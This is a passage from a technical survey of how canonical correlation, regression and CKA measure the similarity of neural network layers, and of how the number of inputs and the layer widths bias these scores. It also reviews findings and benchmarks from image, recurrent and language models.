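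The bias arises because the principal components of a sample differ from those of the population. Let Q contain the average squared inner products between sample and population components, and let M̃ contain those between the population's components and the network's. The average overlap between the sample's components and the network's is then

M = QM̃

If the sample of neurons is large, Q is close to the identity matrix and M is close to M̃. With fewer neurons, each sample component spreads over many population components, an effect physicists call delocalisation. Part of each sample component's length then lies outside the ten directions being compared, which lowers the score. Components with little variance delocalise first. In the simplest model, where one direction has more variance than all the others, there is a sharp threshold below which the sample component has almost no overlap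 with the population component.

Sampling can reverse the ranking of two models because it degrades the low-variance components more. Kang and colleagues constructed a synthetic "brain" and two models. Model 1 overlapped mainly with the brain's first three components, and model 2 with the next three. Model 2 was more similar to the brain when they used the whole population, but model 1 was more similar when they used 200 stimuli and 30 sampled neurons.

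They also proposed a correction for this distortion. The method fits a power law to the variances of the sample's components, uses random matrix theory to calculate Q, and then searches for the M̃ with entries between 0 and 1 that best reproduces the observed overlaps. When the two populations were identical by construction, the method recovered a similarity near 1 from only about 20 neurons, while the raw score was much lower.

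They then tested the method on recordings from V2, a visual area of the primate brain, using only 20 of the 103 recorded neurons. The estimated population similarity was higher than the raw score for every kind of model, and some models overtook others that had higher raw scores. This shows that the correction can matter, but not that it is accurate, because nobody knows the true similarity to the whole of V2. The synthetic test is better evidence of accuracy, though its data followed the power law that the method assumes.

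The two biases can occur together, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Dropping neurons at random to lower the chance baseline also introduces the bias from sampling neurons.

### Noise and the size of the training set

"Sample size" can also mean the number of examples a network trained on, which changes the layers themselves. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) compares the hidden layers of identical networks trained on independent noisy datasets for the same task. It measures how well an input's nearest neighbour in one layer predicts the input's neighbours in the other, but in the simplest case it studies, the result also holds for CCA.

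That case is a network with one hidden layer and no non-linearity. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let SNR be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true weights divided by that of the noise. Under their assumptions, training leaves only one active direction in the hidden layer, and the correlation between the two networks' directions is

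- SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α is above 1
- α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α is below 1

Because each layer has only one direction, this is also the canonical correlation on a large set of test inputs. For an SNR of 5, it is 0.36 at α = 0.5, falls to 0 at α = 1, and rises to 0.83 at α = 2 and 0.98 at α = 10. At α = 1, the interpolation threshold, the network has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, including the noise, so two networks trained with different noise learn different directions.

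Networks with ReLUs showed the same dip near their own threshold, though their similarity did not fall to zero. Convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with random labels as noise, also showed the dip. In all these settings, cleaner data made the layers more alike. However, greater similarity did not always mean better predictions, since in some cases networks with the same test error differed clearly in how well their layers matched.

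Adding test inputs or shuffling rows will not remove these effects, because they are not statistical artefacts. In a study that compares small and large networks on one training set, the networks may fall on different sides of the interpolation threshold, and that alone would make their similarity scores differ.

### Choosing the number of inputs

For a comparison based on R²_CCA or R²_LR, these results suggest the following procedure:

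1. Find the rank of the predictor, which for R²_CCA is the wider layer. Call it r.
2. Choose the highest acceptable baseline b, and use at least n = 1 + r/b inputs. For a layer with 768 independent neurons and a baseline of 0.05, that is 15,361.
3. Count independent inputs, such as photographs or documents, and treat grid positions and tokens as a bonus.
4. If there are too few inputs, keep the same number of principal components, at most b(n − 1), in every layer of the study. Choose that number before looking at any scores.
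5. Compute the score on all n inputs and again on a random half. For R²_LR, the excess is roughly proportional to 1/n, so twice the full score minus the half score estimates the value for unlimited inputs. Scores of 0.60 with 3,001 inputs and 0.55 with 6,001 point to a true value of about 0.50.
6. Shuffle the inputs at least 200 times, in whole groups if they are grouped, and repeat the entire analysis each time, including any search for the best layer.
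7. Report n, both ranks, and the raw and corrected scores, so that readers can work out the baseline for themselves.

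## What CCA and regression have shown about trained networks

The best-known findings from CCA date from 2017 and 2018, before Kornblith and colleagues showed how strongly the number of inputs can distort the scores. Many of them still hold, either because the evidence is a network's accuracy or because the layers compared have the same width and therefore the same chance baseline. Recent work on language models is more vulnerable to this distortion because the layers have thousands of neurons and the datasets are often small.

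### How few directions a layer needs

Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and ran SVCCA on matching layers. They projected a layer's activations onto the top k directions SVCCA found and measured the network's accuracy without retraining it. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. When they kept individual neurons instead, chosen at random or for their large activations, they needed far more of them to reach the same accuracy.

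Raghu and colleagues concluded that each of these directions was spread over five or more neurons on average. When they took the top 20 directions of one layer and kept only the 100 neurons most important to those directions, accuracy fell below what the 20 directions had achieved. They also used the directions to compress the top layers of a network one after another, in one case reducing each layer to 35% of its original size with hardly any loss of performance.

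The number of images matters little here, because too few would make the directions noisier, which would reduce accuracy, not inflate it. A bigger limitation is that neither baseline used principal components. SVCCA picks its directions from a layer's high-variance subspace, so the experiment can't separate the effect of CCA from that of the preliminary SVD. Some reduction in the number of directions needed is also inevitable near the output of a ten-class network, because a linear readout with ten outputs uses at most ten directions of the layer that feeds it.

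### Lower layers settle first

Raghu and colleagues tracked learning by comparing every layer at many points in training with every layer of the finished network. They did this for a convolutional network and a residual network, in which shortcuts carry activations past some layers. In both networks, layers close to the input reached their final form before later ones, except for the very top layers.

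A layer's width stays fixed during training, so a rise in the layer's similarity to its final state can't be due to a change in the chance baseline, unless SVCCA also keeps more directions. Comparing the curves of different layers is less reliable because their baselines may differ.

A training method based on this pattern gives evidence for it that doesn't depend on any similarity score. In "freeze training", each layer of the convolutional network stops updating at a time proportional to its depth, so the third of ten layers stops after 30% of training. The residual network freezes block by block. Over ten runs, this saved computation and slightly improved accuracy on new images, which would be surprising if the lower layers still needed much more training when they were frozen.

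Morcos and colleagues found that lower layers also converge first in LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward. They trained LSTMs on two text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and compared each layer during training with its final version. With PWCCA, the order held in both shallow and deeper networks. In the deeper network, the plain average of the canonical correlations gave noticeably different results, so the finding depends on how one averages.

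Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the directions that settle early remain stable. They compared a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, and selected the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched canonical variables. The best-matched variables remained stable for the rest of training, while the worst-matched quickly became uncorrelated with later versions of the layer. Both groups have 100 dimensions and were measured on the same inputs, so the difference is not an effect of size. It also continues outside the period they used to select the groups, so selection alone does not explain it.

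The layers of one network can also become less similar to each other during training. In *TGO-II* (2026), Kapil and Upla trained a small Vision Transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, on 100 classes of photographs. The average SVCCA score between its layers dropped early in training and then levelled off. Neighbouring layers stayed highly similar, though the fourth and fifth were the least similar pair of neighbours. Kapil and Upla take the drop to mean that layers specialise.

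The comparison used 1,000 images, and this size of Vision Transformer has 384 dimensions per layer, so the chance baseline for R²_CCA would be 0.38 if SVCCA kept them all. A rule that keeps a fixed share of the variance probably keeps more directions as training goes on, because the representations spread out. The extra directions would push the scores up by raising the chance baseline. But they would also bring weaker directions into the average, and these may match poorly even if the strong ones match as well as before. Repeating the comparison with a fixed number of directions would show how much of the drop is due to specialisation.

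### Time steps, classes and architectures

Morcos and colleagues also compared an LSTM's hidden state at each of 20 successive time steps with its state at the last one. Even under CCA, similarity was low until late in the sequence, so the states were not simply linear transformations of one another. When the network instead received the same token repeatedly from early in the text, its states were very similar under CCA. They were much less similar when the repetition began after a long stretch of varied text. The effect of a repeated input therefore depends on the text that came before it.

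Dividing the text among 20 steps leaves each comparison with a twentieth of the tokens, which makes the chance baseline 20 times as high. A higher baseline would raise the similarity scores between steps, so it does not explain why they are low.

Raghu and colleagues also used CCA to see where information about particular classes appears. For a residual network trained on ImageNet, they measured the similarity between each layer and the network's output for one class. Layers became similar to the "firetruck" output earlier in the network than to the outputs for four dog breeds. The similarity curves for breeds that look alike almost coincided. All five classes have the same baseline at any given layer, so the differences between them are safe to interpret. The rise in similarity from layer to layer is harder to interpret because layer width changes.

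On CIFAR-10, a residual network and a plain convolutional one were noticeably similar in their lower layers and progressively less so in their higher ones. The comparison used the Fourier method, which fits each spatial frequency separately, so the similarity expected by chance depends on the number of filters rather than the much larger number of flattened columns. Lower layers usually have fewer filters, so chance alone should make the higher layers look more similar, the opposite of the observed pattern.

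### Which networks end up alike

Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with a single shared set of random labels. Both groups reached almost zero training error, but the second group could do so only by memorising. The researchers averaged each filter's activations over all image positions, then compared the networks in pairs with PWCCA.

In the early layers, all the networks were equally similar, which fits the idea that any image task needs detectors for edges and other simple features. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more alike than the memorising ones. Two memorising networks were no more similar to each other than either was to a network trained on correct labels, even though they had learned identical labels. At the output, the memorising networks agreed on the training images but not on new ones.

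The widest layers in this experiment had 512 filters, and two unrelated layers of that width would have a mean canonical correlation of about 0.09 on all 50,000 training images. This baseline is the same for both groups, so it can't explain the gap between them. The plain average also shows the gap, but not the increase in similarity among the correctly trained networks in the last two layers.

In their second comparison, Morcos and colleagues varied the width of every layer from a quarter to seven times the default, training five networks at each size. Wider networks were more similar to one another. Across pairs, test accuracy and PWCCA distance (one minus the score) had a correlation of −0.96. They suggested that similarity on the training data might predict accuracy without a validation set.

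Width distorts these scores, so Morcos and colleagues controlled for it by using 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer of every network. Without this step, the mean canonical correlation of unrelated layers on 50,000 images would rise from about 0.04 for the narrowest networks to 0.23 for the widest, whose final layers had 3,584 filters. Sampling filters lowers the similarity of wide layers most, but they point out that this bias works against their conclusion.

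The evidence that similarity predicts accuracy is weaker. Accuracy and similarity both increase with width, so a strong correlation across widths does not mean that similarity would identify the more accurate of two equally wide networks. Umar and Laio's networks had equal test error but different similarity, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

The width result does not necessarily extend to large models of different designs. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the upward trend in SVCCA between vision and language models disappeared after calibration.

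Finally, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design with different learning rates, the setting that controls the size of each training step. The networks formed five clusters based on the PWCCA distances between their eighth layers, and these clusters corresponded to the learning rates. One cluster was very different from the other four. All the networks had similar training losses, and many had similar test accuracy, so comparing loss and accuracy would have missed most of the differences. The clusters almost perfectly matched groups that an earlier study had found by deleting filters and recording how fast accuracy fell. This match is the best support for the clusters, because deleting filters involves no similarity score and has no chance baseline.

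### Predicting one language model from another

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison of language models by regression. They studied 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and used ridge regression to predict each model's activations from those of every other model, giving 110 ordered pairs. They took the activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each Transformer layer adds its output, at the last token of each prompt. Before fitting the regressions, they scaled each prompt's activations to length one.

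The prompts came from nine domains, including grade-school mathematics, programming and law, with 600 per domain for fitting and 200 for testing. R² on the test prompts, averaged over all pairs, depended on the amount of data and on the relative depth of the layer:

| Map | Depth 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains, 5,400 prompts | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
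| All domains, 600 prompts | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| One domain, tested on the same domain | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One domain, tested on the other eight | −1.82 | −1.94 | −1.53 | −1.34 | −1.65 |
| Shuffled prompts | −1.67 | −1.44 | −1.07 | −1.08 | −1.18 |

Held-out scoring was essential. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, has 3,584 dimensions per layer. An ordinary in-sample regression on an unrelated predictor of that width would give an R² of 0.66 with 5,400 prompts, higher than any value in the table, and an R² of 1 with 600 prompts.

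Held-out scores err in the other direction, and the table suggests these are still too low. Going from 600 to 5,400 prompts raised R² by 0.17 at a quarter of the depth and by 0.31 at the last layer, and nothing indicates that the gains stop at 5,400. The late layers gained most, so at least part of the apparent decline with depth may come from having too few prompts.

Armstrong and colleagues divide the prediction error by the variance around the mean of the test domain, so a map that always predicts the mean of all nine domains scores below zero. Maps fitted to shuffled prompts can do little better than predicting this mean, so they scored about −1 to −1.7. Maps fitted to one domain did even worse on the others. The lowest average was −3.82, for maps fitted to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested on grade-school mathematics. Even a map fitted to eight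 domains scored −0.62 on the ninth at mid-depth.

The linear relation between two models is real, but it holds only for the kind of text used to fit it. A single map fitted on all nine domains did about as well as nine separate maps. Non-linear maps raised R² by only 0.05 to 0.07. This gain was almost the same on raw activations, so the curvature introduced by scaling activations to length one did not explain it.

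Armstrong and colleagues also computed linear CKA on a slightly larger set of models and got 0.84 at mid-depth, compared with 0.01 for shuffled prompts. CKA can be higher than the R² of 0.47 because it mostly reflects the strongest directions and includes differences between the nine prompt domains, while R² here counts only variation within a domain.

Models from one family can be easier to predict, especially from several layers at once. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) uses the smaller Qwen3 14B to predict the keys and values of Qwen3 32B, which are vectors a model stores for each token so that later tokens can use them. R² averaged 0.56 for keys and 0.32 for values using the smaller model's best single layer, and 0.79 and 0.65 using eight layers. Eight layers also provide eight times as many predictors, which by itself raises R² on the data used for the fit, so the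 size of the gain is informative only on held-out text. If the gain holds there, comparing layers one pair at a time underestimates how much two models share.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, judged linear maps by behaviour instead of R². They mapped one model's final hidden states into another's space and used the second model's output head, which scores possible next tokens, to generate text. They fitted maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 4,000 exam questions, or about 1.55 million pairs of tokens. On 100 new questions, Qwen's states passed through Llama's head gave 70% correct answers, and Llama's states passed through Qwen's head gave 58%, the same accuracies that Qwen and Llama respectively reach on their own. Maps between layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth gave 0% accuracy.

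Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers, which seems to contradict the table above, where R² is highest in the early layers. But they decode through the output head, which is trained on final-layer states. A model's own middle-layer states might also produce nonsense when decoded this way, so the 0% result doesn't show that the middle layers are linearly unrelated.

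They also report that the maps left a residual of about 10⁻¹² at every depth, and infer that the middle layers fit the training pairs perfectly. With a few thousand predictors and 1.55 million rows, a perfect fit would require an exact linear relation between two separately trained models. The residual more likely measures how precisely the computer solved the regression equations. When they tested different training set sizes on another pair of models, the losses were far from zero.

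In other experiments, maps between text-embedding models were fitted on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, then used to classify news stories. Accuracy was 71% to 86%, compared with 92% to 93% for a classifier trained and tested on the target model's own embeddings. A map can therefore keep much of its usefulness on unfamiliar text, even though R² can fall sharply there. Sorting news into four topics depends on only a few directions in the embedding space, whereas an error in any direction, including a constant offset, lowers R².

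### CCA on language models in 2025 and 2026

Gorbett and Jana's use of SVCCA avoids most of the sample-size problem. They kept 64 or 128 components per model, fitted the canonical weights on 10,000 inputs, computed the correlations on 2,000 others, and repeated the analysis with shuffled inputs. With 128 components and 10,000 inputs, the baseline for R²_CCA is only 0.013 even in-sample. They found consistently high correlations between text-embedding models, a result that hardly depends on width.

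*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) reduces each set of activations even further, to ten principal components. It compares a vision-language model's final representations of the same words when the model is given no image, a blank or noisy one, or a real one. With only ten components, 201 words are enough for a baseline of 0.05, but the comparison cannot detect changes outside the ten strongest directions.

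*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) selects certain neurons in each of two language models and reports the first canonical correlation between the two sets. Chance inflates this correlation more than the others because it is the largest. With 50 neurons per model and 1,001 questions, unrelated neurons would score about 0.44. The paper compares its result with the score for randomly chosen neurons, which is a sensible control because chance inflates both scores equally when the numbers of neurons and questions are the same.

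*Looking Inside LLMs* treats each attention head, one of the parallel units through which a Transformer layer draws on earlier tokens, as a node in a network. The researchers recorded each head's activations on 400 abstract reasoning puzzles, 200 at each of two difficulty levels, and averaged them over the tokens of each answer. They then computed the similarity of every pair of heads by adding up Fisher-transformed canonical correlations, keeping 99% of the variance, and connected the most similar quarter of the pairs.

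A network's small-world index is high if a head's neighbours tend to be connected to one another and short paths link the whole network, both relative to random networks in which every head has the same number of connections. On the easier puzzles, the index ranged from 0.92 for Llama-3.2-1B to 1.82 for Qwen3-14B, and the six models ranked in the same order by index as by performance. Over seven training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the index on the harder puzzles rose from 0.46 to 1.19 as performance improved.

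The small number of inputs is a serious concern. Most heads in these models have 128 dimensions, but there are only 200 puzzles per level. If two unrelated heads kept all their dimensions, at least 57 canonical correlations would be exactly 1. Keeping 99% of the variance leaves fewer dimensions, but the number differs between heads, and the score is a sum. On 200 puzzles, two unrelated heads with 30 directions each would score about 11, and two with 60 each would score about 36. Heads that use more directions will therefore tend to be connected even if they have nothing in common. Comparing the network with random ones that have the same number of connections per head removes some of this effect, but the study has no control with shuffled puzzles to show how much remains.

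Several checkpoints have a small-world index below 1, which means they have less small-world structure than a random network. The first Pythia value is 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.67 over three runs, so the order of the early checkpoints is uncertain. Larger models and later checkpoints also differ from smaller and earlier ones in many ways besides the index.

The pruning experiments are stronger evidence that the networks contain useful information. The researchers removed 50% or 70% of each model's weights, sparing the layers and heads that their network marked as important. This harmed text prediction less than competing methods did in all six models. On Qwen3-8B, most of the benefit came from deciding how much to prune in each layer rather than from choosing among the heads within it. The result doesn't depend on what the similarity scores measure, so it would hold even if they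 mainly reflected how many directions each head uses.

Researchers have also begun to compare models by features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active on any input. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a 2025 study by Lan and others found that such features recur across language models. CCA needs many more inputs when applied to feature activations, because an autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. With 16,384 linearly independent features, it takes about 328,000 inputs to lower the baseline to 0.05.

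## Tests of whether the scores detect real similarity

The true similarity of two layers is unknown, so any test of a similarity score needs a stand-in for it. Researchers have used a layer's position in its network, the accuracy of classifiers trained on the layer's activations, and deliberate differences in how they trained the networks. How well CCA and regression do depends heavily on which stand-in the test uses.

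### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues proposed testing a similarity score on two networks that have the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer in the first network, the layer in the second with the highest score should be the one in the same position.

One test compared each of ten small convolutional networks with the nine others. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and had an average accuracy of 89.4%. Each has nine layers, excluding the output layer, so there were 810 layer matches. Random guessing would get 11.1% of them right.

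| Score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% |
| R²_CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Linear CKA correctly matched almost every layer, while R²_CCA and PWCCA did no better than guessing. The mean canonical correlation matched only about 11 layers out of 810, which is far worse than guessing, so it must have systematically ranked the wrong layers higher. PWCCA may have a similar bias, since its accuracy of 11.1% is exactly what a score would get by matching every layer to the same one. Kornblith and colleagues also tried other variance thresholds for SVCCA, but none revealed the order of the layers.

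### How much of the failure comes from width

The layers in these networks differ greatly in width, which affects the chance baseline. The size of the effect depends on how Kornblith and colleagues turned the convolutional activations into matrices, which they don't specify. They probably flattened each image's activations into one row. Using grid positions as rows would have required resizing, because the layers have grids of different sizes. Averaging over positions would have left at most 64 columns per layer, so the number of images would hardly have mattered, but in a related comparison they chose the 50,000 training images because CCA-based scores are sensitive to the number of examples.

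If they did flatten the layers, the design of the network gives these widths and baselines:

| Layer | Grid × filters | Columns | R²_CCA baseline as the wider layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 32 × 32 × 16 | 16,384 | 0.33 |
| 3–5 | 16 × 16 × 32 | 8,192 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 8 × 8 × 64 | 4,096 | 0.08 |
| 7–8 | 6 × 6 × 64 | 2,304 | 0.05 |
| 9 (average over positions) | 64 | 64 | 0.001 |

The following explanation is an inference from these numbers. When we look for layer 8's match, an unrelated layer as wide as layer 1 would score 0.33 and an unrelated layer of the correct width would score 0.05, so the true match has to overcome that difference. For layer 1, the baseline is 0.33 with every partner, but R²_CCA only measures how much of the narrower layer the wider one can predict, and 64 dimensions may be easier to predict than 16,384.

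The mean canonical correlation has a further bias, towards narrow layers. If two sets of correlations have the same mean square, the set with less spread has the higher mean. An unrelated 64-column layer would have a mean canonical correlation of about 0.57 with layer 1, and an unrelated 16,384-column layer about 0.50. The wrong layer was the narrow one, so this bias could explain why the plain average did worse than guessing.

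Regression gave correct matches for four times as many layers as PWCCA, which also suggests that width matters. Kornblith and colleagues made both measures symmetric by adding the scores from the two directions, so when two layers differ in width, the wider one is the target in one direction. In that direction, regression penalises the mismatch and PWCCA does not, because only regression counts the target's variance outside the canonical variables.

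None of this proves that CCA would have succeeded on layers of equal width. One could find out by keeping the same number of principal components in every layer or by scoring the layers on held-out images, but changing the SVCCA threshold does neither.

### The same test on Transformers

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on the encoders of ten of their translation Transformers. Each encoder has 12 sublayers of equal width, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. The baseline is the same for every pair of sublayers, and it is low because there are 75,804 tokens. Even with 1,024 neurons per sublayer, it would be about 0.014 if the tokens were independent.

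The sublayers alternate between attention, which combines information from different tokens, and feed-forward computation, which processes each token separately. Each sublayer normalises its input, multiplies every neuron by a learned factor, applies attention or the feed-forward computation, and adds the result to a running sum. The percentage of correct matches depends on where one records the activations:

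| Score | After normalising | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward | After adding to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²_CCA | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

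R²_CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. This fits the explanation based on width and sample size but doesn't confirm it, because the architecture, task and data also changed.

The scaling step multiplies each neuron by a learned non-zero factor, which leaves R²_CCA unchanged. Linear CKA's accuracy rises from 78.6% to 95.6% after scaling, so the factors must contain information about a sublayer's position that CCA misses. After scaling, linear CKA also shows a checkerboard pattern, in which attention sublayers resemble one another, as do feed-forward sublayers. This pattern is consistent across networks, but CCA cannot detect it.

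After the addition to the running sum, the scores that weight directions by variance did worst. This may be because a few strong directions persist in the sum from one sublayer to the next. These directions would dominate regression and linear CKA, making neighbouring sublayers harder to distinguish.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) ran the layer-matching test on several architectures. As in the original experiment, PWCCA did poorly and linear CKA did very well, but every method did poorly on Vision Transformers, even though their layers all have the same width. CKA can also fail on convolutional networks. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) compared two residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, and CKA matched the fifth layer to the wrong layer.

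### Whether layer matching is a fair criterion

Two networks may perform the same step at different depths. One might detect fur in its fourth layer and another in its fifth. Still, linear CKA's 99.3% result shows that layers in the same position have something measurable in common, at least in these small networks, so a score that finds no similarity between them is missing something.

High accuracy does not prove that a score measures what the layers represent. The nine flattened layers have five distinct widths (numbers of columns). A score that compared only widths and broke ties at random would on average match one layer of each width correctly. Its accuracy would be 5/9, or 56%, which is higher than regression's, even though it never uses the activations. Linear CKA does not work this way, and on the Transformers comparing widths would be no better than guessing. But the convolutional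 test alone cannot rule out that a score succeeds partly because it reflects properties of the architecture.

The test also uses only the order of the scores. A measure could score every pair of layers between 0.98 and 0.99 and still pass. Matching a layer to its neighbour counts as the same error as matching it to a layer at the other end of the network. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) repeats the test on ten networks of the same design and also measures how fast similarity falls as layers get further apart, as well as the margin between the correct match and the highest-scoring wrong one. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applies the original criterion to language models, using five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

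A more basic objection is that R²_CCA may correctly measure something other than what the layer-matching test is meant to assess. If a wide early layer contains everything that a linear readout could extract from a narrow later layer, R²_CCA should be 1, but the test counts that as a mistake.

### Checking scores against what layers can do

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt argued for basing such tests on behaviour. They held that a similarity score, like a medical test, should respond to changes that matter (sensitivity) and ignore changes that do not (specificity). They compared PWCCA, linear CKA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance.

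The Procrustes distance is the distance left between two layers after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. Ding and colleagues first scale each layer to a Frobenius norm of one, which makes the squared distance 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*. This formula uses the activations themselves rather than the orthonormal bases used to compute the mean canonical correlation. In the running example, the corresponding similarity, ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖), is 32/104 = 0.31, between linear CKA (0.05) and R²_CCA (0.68).

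The first tests were two informal checks on BERT, a Transformer that reads text. The specificity check compared pairs of models with different random starting weights. According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of two models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. Unequal width cannot explain this result, because all BERT layers have 768 neurons. Linear CKA did better, rating the other model's seventh layer as closer than the fourth or tenth layer of the same model. The Procrustes distance could separate layers only when they were four or five apart.

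For sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest. They recorded when the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two models with different seeds. They also trained linear classifiers on what was left to tell positive from negative film reviews, a task on which guessing gives 50%. For BERT's last layer, the results were:

| Score | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
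|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier started at 80%, so linear CKA registered the change only after more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing had gone.

If a layer has 100 directions with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and we keep only the first three, linear CKA between the full and truncated layers is 0.997. It is this high because linear CKA depends on the squares of the variances. The Procrustes similarity is 0.91, and the R²_LR for predicting the full layer is 0.83. The R²_CCA for predicting the full layer's orthonormal basis is only 0.03, but this value depends on which layer is the target. Under the usual convention, the target is the narrower layer, which here is the truncated one. The full layer predicts it perfectly, so R²_CCA would be 1 despite the deletion.

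### The four benchmarks of Ding and colleagues

The informal checks assume that a change of seed doesn't matter, which is not always true. Ding and colleagues therefore built benchmarks that need no such assumption:

1. Collect many versions of a layer, and measure how well each one, or the model it comes from, performs on a task.
2. Take the best-performing version as the reference.
3. For every other version, record its distance from the reference and its difference in performance.
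4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the versions that differ most in performance are also the furthest from the reference.

The table gives the results for language models. Those for R²_CCA come from the appendix, averaged over layers where there are several.

| What varies | Measure of performance | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA | R²_CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
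| Seed and depth | Classifier, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Seed and depth | Classifier, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Seed and deleted components | Classifier, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Linear CKA ranked first when depth varied but tied with R²_CCA for last when the researchers deleted components. The first two results for R²_CCA are less certain than the others because the p-values printed beside them are 1.0, which would fit a correlation of the opposite sign. The significance test most likely used similarities where it should have used distances.

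The last row describes 100 copies of one trained BERT model, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They performed alike on ordinary sentence pairs. On pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed on ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences. R²_CCA did slightly better than PWCCA here, although Ding and colleagues left R²_CCA out of the main text because PWCCA had performed far better overall. In the final layer, the rank correlation was 0.61 for R²_CCA and 0.19 for linear CKA.

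All the scores performed poorly on the fourth benchmark, which measured the accuracy of smaller BERT models on unusual inputs. The models differed in both their original training seed and their fine-tuning seed. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24 for sentence pairs involving antonyms, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for pairs involving numbers. For image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs, the correlation was about 0.06 for both the Procrustes distance and linear CKA. PWCCA is missing from the image results because the layers had more neurons than there were images.

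Ding and colleagues favoured the Procrustes distance because it was always the best score or close to it. They suggest that CCA gives too much weight to weak directions. These directions can easily carry over from layer to layer within one network, but they contain different noise in networks with different seeds.

### ReSi and the range of possible tests

The largest comparison so far is a benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*. Its 2025 version covers 24 scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. (A graph here is a network of linked items, such as papers that cite one another.) Two of its six tests use the models' predictions as the stand-in for true similarity:

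- *Accuracy difference.* For ten models that differ only in seed, similar layers should go with similar accuracy.
- *Output difference.* For the same models, similar layers should go with similar predictions on each input.

The other four use differences that the researchers created or that come with the architecture:

- *Random labels.* Models trained with the same share of random labels should be more alike than models trained with different shares.
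- *Shortcuts.* The same should hold for models trained with the same share of giveaway clues, such as a coloured dot that reveals an image's class.
- *Augmentation.* The same should hold for models trained with the same amount of added noise.
- *Layer order.* Within one network, layers that are closer together should be more alike.

ReSi includes PWCCA, SVCCA and regression but does not list R²_CCA. However, its eigenspace overlap score is the sum of squared canonical correlations divided by the larger width, which equals R²_CCA for centred layers of equal width. For the same layers, another ReSi score, GULP with its penalty set to zero, equals √(2p₁(1 − R²_CCA)), a distance that ranks pairs in the same order. The two scores give mostly similar results in the published examples, as expected.

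The table shows those examples for a graph model (GraphSAGE), a language model (BERT) and an image model (ResNet18), in that order. Higher values are better in every row. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other three measure how well a score separates the groups, where 1 is perfect separation.

| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | Eigenspace overlap | Regression | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
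| Accuracy difference | −0.05, −0.33, −0.02 | 0.01, −0.08, 0.29 | −0.27, −0.38, 0.05 | 0.17, −0.38, 0.19 | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 |
| Output difference | 0.38, −0.32, 0.13 | 0.23, 0.47, 0.21 | 0.38, −0.21, 0.09 | 0.48, 0.02, 0.21 | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 |
| Random labels | 0.44, 0.27, 0.81 | 0.80, 0.64, 1.00 | 0.42, 0.36, 0.84 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.91 | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 |
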